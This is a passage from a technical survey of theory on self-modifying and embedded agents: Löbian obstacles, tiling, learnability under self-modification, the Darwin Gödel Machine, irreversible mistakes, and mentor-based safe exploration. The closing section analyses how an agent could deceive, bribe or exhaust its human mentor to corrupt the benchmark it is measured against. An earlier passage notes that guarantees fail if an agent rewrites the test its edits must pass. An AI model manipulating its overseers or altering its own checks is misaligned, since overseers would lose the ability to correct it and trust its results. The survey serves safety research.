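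The search can also be very slow. In phase $i$, it runs every proof-writing program $w$ whose prior probability $P(w)$ is at least $2^{-i}$, for $2^iP(w)$ steps each. This takes at most a constant multiple of the time that the most suitable program would need alone, but the constant is roughly $1/P(w)$ for that program, or about a trillion if its prior probability is $2^{-40}$.

Schmidhuber is not troubled by improvements that the machine cannot prove, because "humans cannot do much either" in such cases. This is hard to accept as stated, because people often adopt new methods on the evidence of trials, without proof that the methods are better.

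### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that the benefit of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher outweighs the small downside of making the change. However, a faster searcher helps only if acting on its proofs helps, and a formal system cannot in general prove this about its own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft on tiling agents. A property tiles if an agent that has it would not choose to remove it from later versions of itself, so the property repeats from one version to the next like tiles across a floor.

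Suppose an agent takes an action $b$ only after proving $b\to G$ in a formal system $T$, meaning that $b$ is compatible with its goal $G$, such as the absence of any disaster. The agent is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. As before, $\Box P$ means that $P$ is provable in $T$.

1. The agent cannot list the successor's actions in advance. If it could, it would have little need of a successor.
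2. It does know the successor's rule. If the successor takes $b$, then $T$ has a proof of $b\to G$, so $\Box(b\to G)$ holds.
3. It wants to conclude that if the successor takes $b$, then $G$ holds.
4. For this it needs $\Box(b\to G)\to(b\to G)$, for every action $b$ that the successor might take.
5. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove that statement only if it can already prove $b\to G$.
6. The agent can therefore approve the successor only by proving in advance that each of its possible actions is safe.

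Suppose one of those actions is to close a valve that the agent has never examined. The agent cannot rule out that closing it is unsafe even though $T$ contains a proof that it is safe. Yet the agent would close the valve itself if it found such a proof. The agent therefore cannot approve a copy of itself that uses exactly its own standards, which is a different problem from the familiar one that some safe edits have no proof of safety.

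An agent can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker system. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that everything $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ make the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and after 100 generations the agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve any more successors in this way.

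Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft includes a way to keep the same system throughout, called parametric polymorphism. It adds a symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified natural number, and a rule that if the system proves a statement about $\kappa$, and $\kappa$ is above zero, then the statement holds with $\kappa-1$ in place of $\kappa$. The rule is safe because it is empty when $\kappa=0$, and for each larger number it relies only on what holds for the number below. The agent requires a proof that an action avoids disaster for the next $\kappa$ steps, and its successor, one step later, requires the same. By the rule, the agent can infer that the successor's actions avoid disaster for $\kappa-1$ steps, which together with the current step makes $\kappa$. The proof works for any value of $\kappa$, so it covers every finite stretch of time.

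A drawback of this method is that it restricts the agent's goals. Everything the system proves must also be true for $\kappa=0$, and "the task is complete within $\kappa$ steps" is false for $\kappa=0$ unless the agent has already finished. The method therefore suits an agent that must keep avoiding something, but is not directly suited to one that must complete a task.

In a 2015 report on Vingean reflection, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied how an agent can reason about a successor more intelligent than itself. They argued that formal models should respect the Vingean principle that an agent has to trust such a successor for general reasons, without predicting what it will do. They split the agent into a suggester, which can be arbitrarily complex, and a simple verifier, which carries out a suggestion only if it comes with a proof of safety and otherwise takes a default action.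 An agent that builds a better suggester then needs to reason only about the verifier. However, the agent is limited to the default action whenever no proof is available, and the Löbian obstacle returns as soon as it tries to replace the verifier.

Earlier work by Fallenstein and Soares on endlessly postponed tasks showed that more trust is not always better. Suppose an agent or one of its successors must press a button once, at any time. An agent that trusts its successors completely may reason that it can wait, because the next version will make sure the button gets pressed. If every version reasons this way, none of them presses it. Fallenstein and Soares used proofs because they had no better formal model of an agent reasoning about a more intelligent one, and they did not expect real agents to act only on proofs.

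A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, questioned how much the obstacle matters. The commenter argued that if designers keep one level of the learning algorithm fixed, the rest can still become very powerful, and it may be easier to show that the result has desirable properties. This is a reasonable way to avoid the obstacle, but the agent can never improve the fixed level, and the designers have to protect it from the agent and anything else that might alter it.

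### Trust between agents that use probabilities

Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, used this opening to sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. Their agents follow updateless decision theory. In its original version, the agent responds to an observation $o$ with

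$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb E_p\big[u\mid \pi^*(o)=a\big].$$

The expectation uses the agent's prior $p$ and not its beliefs after seeing $o$, which is why the theory is called updateless.

An example shows why this matters for tiling. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$10, and on tails, it pays the agent \$100 only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth \$45 on average. An agent that updates its beliefs refuses to pay after seeing heads, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself to pay, whereas an updateless agent pays without rewriting itself.

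The original version can also fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets \$10 for choosing green twice, \$5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that its other choice is red is above 2/3, it chooses red, and would gain by rewriting itself to coordinate better. A later version, which picks the entire policy at once, chooses green twice. Demski and colleagues prove that this version never strictly prefers to modify itself if utility depends only on outward behaviour, because any self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same without self-modification. They find this result unsatisfying because a single computation settles every choice in advance, so no version of the agent has to trust another.

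Their main theorem concerns the original version. It states that such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself, given five assumptions:

- Each edit changes the response to one other observation and cannot force further edits.
- An edit is worth exactly as much as an outwardly identical action by an agent that would have given the edited response anyway.
- The agent knows that its choices follow the formula above, although it may not know what they are.
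- The best response to one observation, judged alone, is also the best when the agent makes its best unmodified response to the other.
- If the agent leaves a response to its decision rule, it expects at least as much utility as from the best pair of responses it could name.

The proof compares making an edit with leaving the later choice open. By the second assumption, an edit is worth the same as some pair of responses, so it is worth no more than the best pair. By the last assumption, leaving the later response to the decision rule does at least as well as the best pair. The third and fourth assumptions ensure that the later self will follow that rule. The agent therefore gains nothing by fixing the later response now.

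This respects the Vingean principle, because the agent need not predict its later actions. But Demski and colleagues admit that the last assumption comes close to violating the principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The second assumption also fails when others can read the agent's code and react to an edit, as the interviewer of security guards does.

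A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to overrate fixing a response by up to $\varepsilon$. A self-modifying action can then look better than the alternatives by at most $\varepsilon$, because the rest of the proof does not amplify the error. The note then uses the auction-based agent of Oesterheld and colleagues to show that such errors shrink to zero on average over many rounds, given either further conditions on how the agent's choices interact or a requirement to explore.

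An average is weak protection here, because one permanent edit in an early round could do lasting damage. Demski and colleagues also point out that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent edit was good, because it will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

### When better scores destroy the ability to learn

An edit that provably raises an agent's utility now can still make the agent a worse learner. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (later retitled *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*), Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when this happens. They divide self-modification into five axes: the agent's training algorithm, its hypothesis class, its architecture, the machine it runs on, and the rule by which it proposes and approves edits. In their model, the agent makes an edit when it can prove that the edit immediately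 raises utility, whereas the Gödel machine would also count the later edits it might miss by switching now.

Their standard of learning is distribution-free learnability. A class of hypotheses is learnable in this sense if some fixed number of examples is enough to find a nearly best hypothesis with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from. A classical result links this to the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the number is at least $k$" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single number either way but cannot label 3 "yes" and 5 "no". The class of all lookup tables has an infinite VC dimension, because for any set of labels there is a table that fits it.

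Let $\mathcal G$ contain every hypothesis in every class that the agent's edits could ever lead to. Wang and colleagues prove that distribution-free learnability survives self-modification exactly when

$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal G)\le K<\infty .$$

If the bound holds, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss on $m$ training examples differs from the expected loss by at most about $\sqrt{(K+\log(1/\delta))/m}$ for every hypothesis in $\mathcal G$ at once. With $K=100$, $m=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, taking the unknown constant factor as 1, this limit is about 0.10. With $K=10{,}000$ it is about 1, which is uninformative because losses lie between 0 and 1. If no bound holds, no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

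An early version of the paper required a bound only on each class separately, which is not enough. A class with one hypothesis has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can move through infinitely many such classes may be able to reach a hypothesis that fits any data.

Wang and colleagues show that locally rational edits can cross the boundary by constructing an agent whose utility never falls when its fit to the data improves and always rises with VC dimension. They assume that from any class, some edit raises the VC dimension by at least 1 without worsening the best fit. Each such edit provably increases utility, so the agent accepts it, and after $t$ edits the VC dimension has grown by at least $t$. The edits never stop, so the VC dimension grows without bound and learnability fails.

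This construction depends heavily on the bonus for capacity, and few designers would reward size for its own sake. Wang and colleagues answer that the boundary applies to any rule that permits unlimited growth. An agent could plausibly cross the boundary without a bonus if noisy data kept arriving and it enlarged its class each time to fit the latest errors. It would then lose a guarantee about the worst case. But large neural networks often predict well even though bounds of this kind are useless for them, and Wang and colleagues say they are not claiming that such models fail.

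An agent that edits its own hardware or memory can lose the ability to learn a task even with finite capacity. The number-threshold rules above are easy to learn on an ordinary computer. But a learner that moves to a machine with a fixed number of memory states will eventually fail to distinguish two training samples that require different thresholds, and will then make errors that more data cannot remove.

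### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept an edit only if it passes two checks. Let $\hat R_V$ be the average loss on a validation set that the agent did not train on, and let $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ be its predictors before and after the edit. The first check is

$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}})\le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}})-(2\varepsilon_V+\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the improvement the designers insist on and $\varepsilon_V$ is a margin for sampling error. The second check is that every hypothesis in the new class belongs to a family fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most $K(m)$. This cap may depend on the number of training examples $m$.

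The designers choose $\varepsilon_V$ so that, with probability at least $1-\delta_V$, validation loss and true loss differ by at most $\varepsilon_V$ for every predictor in the family. When this holds, the new predictor's true loss is at most its validation loss plus $\varepsilon_V$. By the first check, that sum is at most the old predictor's validation loss minus $(\varepsilon_V+\tau)$, which is at most the old predictor's true loss minus $\tau$. Every accepted edit therefore lowers the true loss by at least $\tau$. With probability at least $1-\delta_V-\delta$, the final predictor's true loss is also within about $\sqrt{(K(m)+\log(1/\delta))/m}$ of the best in its class.

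The chance of failure does not grow with the number of edits, because one margin covers the entire family. This is a considerable advantage over the self-modifying agents that Tětek and colleagues studied, whose errors can compound over time. The agent can also make only a limited number of edits. If its true loss starts at 0.4, the lowest loss in the family is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 0.01, it can make at most 30.

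The rule is strict, though. With a cap of 100, 10,000 validation examples, $\delta_V=0.05$ and the constant again taken as 1, $\varepsilon_V$ is about 0.10. An edit then has to reduce validation loss by about 0.21 to pass, so the agent would reject most real improvements. With a million examples, the required reduction falls to about 0.03.

The early version of the paper reported numerical experiments that the later version leaves out. A policy that kept changing its hypothesis class ended with a test loss of 0.409, while the two-gate rule accepted a few edits, stopped, and ended at 0.350. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the researchers had set up the comparison policy to keep expanding.

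Two of the assumptions are hard for an embedded agent to meet. The first is that the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but an embedded agent's actions affect what it sees next. The second is that nothing weakens the gate. Wang and colleagues require either that nobody can change the approval rule or that every permitted change to it preserves the cap, so the designers must leave something fixed, as they would with a permanent verifier.

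### Benchmarks in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that drops the requirement to prove a change beneficial before accepting it. They consider such a proof impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For instance, whether a new testing tool helps a coding agent depends on the task and on how the agent's underlying language model was trained, and no known axioms determine the answer.

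The system starts with one coding agent, made of a fixed language model and a little Python code that gives it tools. At each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks from SWE-bench, which contains faults and feature requests from real software projects, or Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages. One run on SWE-bench took 80 iterations and about two weeks.

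| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the language model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent found on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent found on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

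The improvements were mostly practical, such as more precise editing tools and trying a task several times and picking the best attempt. They carried over to other language models and to tasks that the search had not used, so the system did more than adapt to particular test questions. But the gain on Polyglot shrank from 24 points on a 50-task test to 16.5 on the full benchmark. With 50 tasks, chance alone moves a score of 38 per cent by about 7 points either way, and a search that keeps the highest score tends to pick an agent that was lucky.

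The system archives every new agent that runs and can still edit code, whether or not the edit raised its score. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent includes two versions, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents and that the two-gate rule would have rejected. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest version, a bad edit made later progress harder and the results were worse. The results were also worse when the original agent made all the edits, which suggests that the agents became better at modifying code as well as at solving tasks.

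That last point bears on the design's main assumption, that an agent with a higher benchmark score is also better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that this does not always hold. They judge an agent by how well its descendants perform. According to a survey in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), they prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value from the few descendants it has had time to produce, so the result shows what a test should measure but does not give the certainty of a proof.

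A benchmark also covers only what its designers thought to include. Zhang and colleagues warn that edits can raise the score while introducing vulnerabilities or unwanted behaviour. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

In the original system, agents could not alter the archive or how it selected parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that keeps the archive but puts the procedure for generating edits in the same program as the agent, so the agent can rewrite that procedure too. This need not undermine a guarantee like the two-gate rule's, which holds regardless of how the edits are generated. The guarantee would fail if an agent could rewrite the test its edits have to pass.

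The archive also makes every edit reversible, because it keeps the parent of each new version. The isolated environment contains the effects of the new version's tests. An agent that can test an edit only by running it in the world has neither protection.

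## Irreversible mistakes and the safety constraints that guard against them

An agent that acts in the world without a sandbox or an archive has to get some decisions right the first time. Leike uses two small environments to show why no learning algorithm can promise this. In environment $\mu_1$, taking action $\alpha$ at the first step leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, and taking $\beta$ leads to "heaven", where it is 1 forever. In environment $\mu_2$, the two actions have the opposite effects. The best policy for either environment earns 1 at every step, so the regrets after $m$ steps are

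$$R_m(\alpha,\mu_1)=m,\quad R_m(\beta,\mu_1)=0,\quad R_m(\alpha,\mu_2)=0,\quad R_m(\beta,\mu_2)=m.$$

Choosing at random does not prevent linear regret. An agent that takes $\alpha$ with probability $p$ has expected regret $pm$ in $\mu_1$ and $(1-p)m$ in $\mu_2$. These add up to $m$, so at least one is $m/2$ or more, which grows in proportion to time.

Even if the agent knows both environments perfectly and has unlimited computing power, it can find out which one it is in only by making a move it cannot take back. Dualistic agents face this problem too, but an embedded agent has more to lose, because a bad move can destroy the agent or damage the code it learns with.

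### Resets and recoverable mistakes

Most regret bounds in reinforcement learning avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two common ways to do this. One is to divide time into episodes and return the environment to its starting state after each, so that a fatal mistake affects at most one episode. The other is to keep the episodes without the reset, and compare the agent in each episode only with the best it could still have done after its earlier actions. An agent stuck in an inescapable state where every action is equally bad then has no further regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret over sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

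The other way is to assume that the environment has no traps. Leike's version of this assumption, recoverability, requires that

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb E^{\pi^*}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb E^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\;\to\;0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $V^*_\mu$ is the highest value that any policy can achieve from then on, and $\pi^*$ is the policy that achieves it. If an agent behaves as badly as possible until step $t$ and then switches to $\pi^*$, it must be able to do almost as well from that point as if it had followed $\pi^*$ all along.

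Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discounting. Suppose that after a mistake an agent needs ten steps without reward before it can again earn 1 per step. With $\gamma=0.9$, those ten steps account for 65 per cent of the remaining weight however late the mistake comes, so the environment is not recoverable. If the weight on step $t$ is instead $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the agent gives relatively more weight to the distant future as time passes. The same detour then loses about 5 per cent of the remaining value at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step 1,000,000, so the mistake is recoverable. No discounting makes a fatal crash recoverable.

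### Bayes-optimality and the dogmatic prior

Theorists can also give up on low regret in every environment and ask for a Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected value under some prior. AIXI is Bayes-optimal by construction. Bayes-optimality does not require the agent to avoid traps it cannot foresee. If an agent thinks $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ equally likely, both first moves have an expected value of 1/2, so both are Bayes-optimal.

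The weakness of this standard is that a bad enough prior makes almost any behaviour optimal. Leike shows this with the dogmatic prior, a construction from joint work with Hutter. Take any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, however poor, and an ordinary mixture of environments $\xi$. Give each environment a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but pays 0 forever after the first deviation. If $\rho$ is the same mixture made up of the twins, the dogmatic mixture is

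$$\xi'=\varepsilon\,\xi+(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho .$$

1. While the agent follows $\pi$, each environment and its twin produce the same percepts, so no observation shifts weight from $\rho$ to $\xi$.
2. Following $\pi$ is therefore worth as much under $\xi'$ as it is under $\xi$.
3. Deviating is worth at most $\varepsilon$, because it earns nothing in the twins and at most 1 in the ordinary environments.
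4. As long as $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$, the agent follows $\pi$.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, an agent whose policy earns 0.3 per step will stick to it even if another policy would really earn 1. Leike gives the example of an agent that gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ is right about every third bit, the dogmatic agent earns 1/3 per step, which is less than it would get by guessing. (An agent that cares only about the next reward is immune, since a threat about later rewards cannot deter it.)

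AIXI's prior depends on the choice of a universal computer, and the computer behind the dogmatic prior looks fairly ordinary by one natural measure. It can run any program written for the original computer if the program is lengthened by $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ bits, which is 7 bits when $\varepsilon=0.01$. In pure prediction, changing the universal computer adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike shows that no such result can hold for AIXI, because an agent's beliefs about danger affect what it observes. One can fairly object that nobody would choose the dogmatic prior, and a designer could exclude computers with a hell built in, but theorists have no accepted test for which universal computers are natural.

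Bayes-optimal agents learn to act well in some classes of environments, such as those with finitely many states where every state remains reachable, provided that the agent's horizon keeps growing. These environments have no traps, so Bayes-optimality gives the weakest guarantees in environments that do, where mistakes matter most because they can't be undone.

### Agents that never stop exploring

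Asymptotic optimality is a standard that does not depend on a prior. A policy $\pi$ meets it if, in every environment $\mu$ of some class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\;\to\;0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the optimal value and the policy's own value goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap averaged over time goes to zero with probability 1, and asymptotically optimal in mean if the expected gap goes to zero. Both values are calculated from the agent's actual history. An agent in hell therefore counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

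*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments under any reasonable discounting, though weakly optimal policies exist under some discounting, including geometric. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an agent that explores at random and does so more when it expects to learn more. With a bounded horizon, Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

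Thompson sampling is a simpler method. In Leike's version, the agent repeatedly draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, then follows the best policy for that environment over its effective horizon, the stretch of future that carries nearly all the discount weight. Leike proves that this is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. Informally, if the agent draws an environment that is too optimistic, it receives lower rewards than predicted and assigns that environment less probability. If it draws one that is too pessimistic, it may learn nothing. But the true environment always keeps some probability, so the agent keeps drawing it or something close to it, and the higher rewards that follow are evidence against the pessimistic environment.

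This willingness to test every optimistic hypothesis is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They prove that if nearly maximal reward forever is unattainable in the true environment, then with probability 1 any event $E$, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or stops being accessible. Here $E$ is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a computable policy, followed for $k$ steps, would cause $E$ with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$.

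The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything, over and over.

1. Suppose that, in some recurring situation, the agent tries a certain course of action only $n$ times.
2. Some computable environment matches the true one exactly until the attempt numbered $n+1$, and pays the maximum reward forever after that.
3. Nothing the agent observes can distinguish the two environments, so it behaves the same way in both.
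4. In the second environment, one more attempt would always have been worth 1, while the agent's actual behaviour is worth less by some fixed margin.
5. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the assumption. It must try the course of action infinitely often.
6. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero.

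With $\varepsilon=0.001$, an agent has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand attempts and about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving ten thousand. The result for weakly optimal agents is almost the same, except that the event may not happen if the opportunities for it stop recurring with any regular frequency. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling and Inq end up destroyed or incapacitated even if the assumption about unattainable reward fails.

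"Incapacitated" means that the agent can no longer bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues argue that for a capable agent in the real world, this would be a huge loss of ability. That is debatable, because an agent whose operators removed every hazard would also count as incapacitated. The theorem also doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated. It relies on environments in which, say, the thousandth jump off a cliff leads to paradise. An agent that rules out such environments in advance can avoid the conclusion, but it needs to know which ones to rule out.

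The theorem need not apply to AIXI, because AIXI may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent with $\gamma=0.9$ that can always get a reward of 1/2 per step. A second action gives no reward until some unknown date and a reward of 1 after that, but the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the date never coming. Trying the second action at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, its probability that the date will ever come falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again.

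Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, given the dangers. But an agent with a dogmatic prior stops for a bad reason, and the definition of Bayes-optimality doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent can avoid some of these risks by learning from someone who already knows the dangers. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which either takes the action it considers best or lets a mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Because it starts with finite uncertainty, the amount it has left to learn shrinks, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. If its horizon is bounded and its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's real policy, its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

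Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which about a fifth of the cells were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward on average than the mentor, Inq and Thompson sampling, and it deferred on about 7 per cent of steps. But the theorem does not guarantee safety, because Mentee can still fall into a trap while following its own estimates, and the theorem compares it with a mentor who starts from wherever Mentee has ended up.

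Regret in Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning does include the value lost to traps, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the start. The agent can delegate any action to an advisor. In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that destroy long-run value and take a long-run optimal action with probability above some $\varepsilon$. The agent has $N$ hypotheses, each describing a finite-state environment and the advisor's behaviour in it.

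The agent picks actions by a version of Thompson sampling. It takes an action itself only if the advisor has some chance of taking that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. Since the advisor takes only safe actions, any action the agent takes itself is also safe if the true hypothesis is among those remaining. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$, so there is a small risk, at most about $N\eta$, that it discards the true one and loses this protection.

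With rewards scaled so that regret lies between 0 and 1, Kosoy proves that

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\gamma)\le C\Big(N^6\ln N\,\big(\tfrac1\varepsilon+|\mathcal A|\big)(\bar t+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $\bar t$ measures the cost of mistakes that are not fatal, and $C$ is a constant. The number of delegations grows only like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent looks 100 million steps ahead, so that $1-\gamma=10^{-8}$, these two powers are 0.01 and 100.

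The other factors are large, though. With ten hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\bar t=1$ and $C$ taken as 1, the bound on regret falls below 0.1 only when the agent looks more than 500 billion steps ahead. The result still shows that low regret is possible with traps and without resets. The agent also has to outperform its advisor, because an advisor that picks safe actions at random can meet the requirements and still earn little reward.

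### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent with finitely many states can eventually ask about all of them, but a real agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many possible inputs. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $y$ on input $x$. The chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of these numbers, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

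$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require this total to go to zero as $T$ grows. Sublinear regret would be too weak, because it allows any number of catastrophes as long as they become rarer.

Their main assumption is local generalization, which limits the harm in applying the mentor's answer for one input to a similar input:

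$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

This is not enough by itself. If any algorithm asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 requests, with $L=1$. The agent makes no request in at least 90 per cent of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds about 1 in 40,000 to the risk on average, but after about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

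The agent succeeds if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. For example, it is enough that the class has finite VC dimension and no small region of inputs is too likely. The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's choices, which keeps mistakes rare. To limit the harm from each mistake, it asks for help when an input is far from every earlier input where the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. If inputs have $n$ dimensions, the regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of requests grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms and constants.

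With one dimension and a million steps, those powers give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 requests for help. With ten dimensions, they give about 0.52 and 720,000, so the agent would ask for help most of the time and still be unsafe. The result also guarantees only that the agent is nearly as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

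*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this work from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The environment may have infinitely many states, some mistakes may be permanent, and nobody resets the agent. Regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus the agent's total reward. Under local generalization and standard learning assumptions, both the regret and the number of requests for help are sublinear.

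The proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns high reward. Intuitively, the agent never learns what counts as a catastrophe, so its guarantee has to cover many possible definitions at once, including the loss of future reward. Regret again rises with the number of dimensions $n$. It grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which after a million steps is about 0.03 per step with one dimension and about 0.53 with ten.

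Plaut and colleagues note that Kosoy's agent can eventually earn optimal reward with a mediocre mentor, whereas theirs is only guaranteed to match its mentor. Their agent, however, needs neither a finite list of hypotheses nor the usually intractable calculation of its beliefs about them.

### Pessimism about the unprecedented

Cohen and Hutter proposed a different kind of caution in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case value over that set. Raising the level adds models and makes the agent more pessimistic. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent sometimes lets a mentor act for it.

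If the agent is pessimistic enough and an assumption about its class of models holds, then with high probability it will never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to list the events that worry them. The agent's value also comes to match or exceed the mentor's, and its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues classify this as a reward guarantee that ignores losses from earlier errors. The protection against new events also doesn't cover any kind of harmful event that the mentor has already caused, because that event now has a precedent.

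| Result | What it guarantees | Requests for help | What the mentor must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Value at least the mentor's in the long run, from the agent's current position | Probability goes to 0 | Follows a policy among the agent's hypotheses |
| Kosoy | Regret against the best policy of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ | Order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ | Always safe, sometimes optimal |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Added risk of catastrophe of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ | Order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ | Follows a fixed policy from a known learnable class |
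| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Sublinear regret against the mentor | Sublinear | Follows a policy that carries over to similar states |
| Pessimistic agent | With high probability, causes no unprecedented event | Probability goes to 0 | Does not set harmful precedents |

### When the agent can influence the mentor

In all of these results, the mentor follows a fixed policy. But a human mentor is part of the same world as an embedded agent, which might deceive, bribe or exhaust them. Kosoy's advisor responds only to the current state. That state could include the advisor's beliefs and mood, but the theorem would then require the advisor to act safely in every state, including those where the agent has misled them.

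Mentee's mentor responds to the entire history, so the model allows for the agent manipulating the mentor. However, the theorem compares Mentee with what the mentor would do from the present history onwards. If the agent has already corrupted the mentor's judgement, this benchmark is worse, and the agent can meet it easily.

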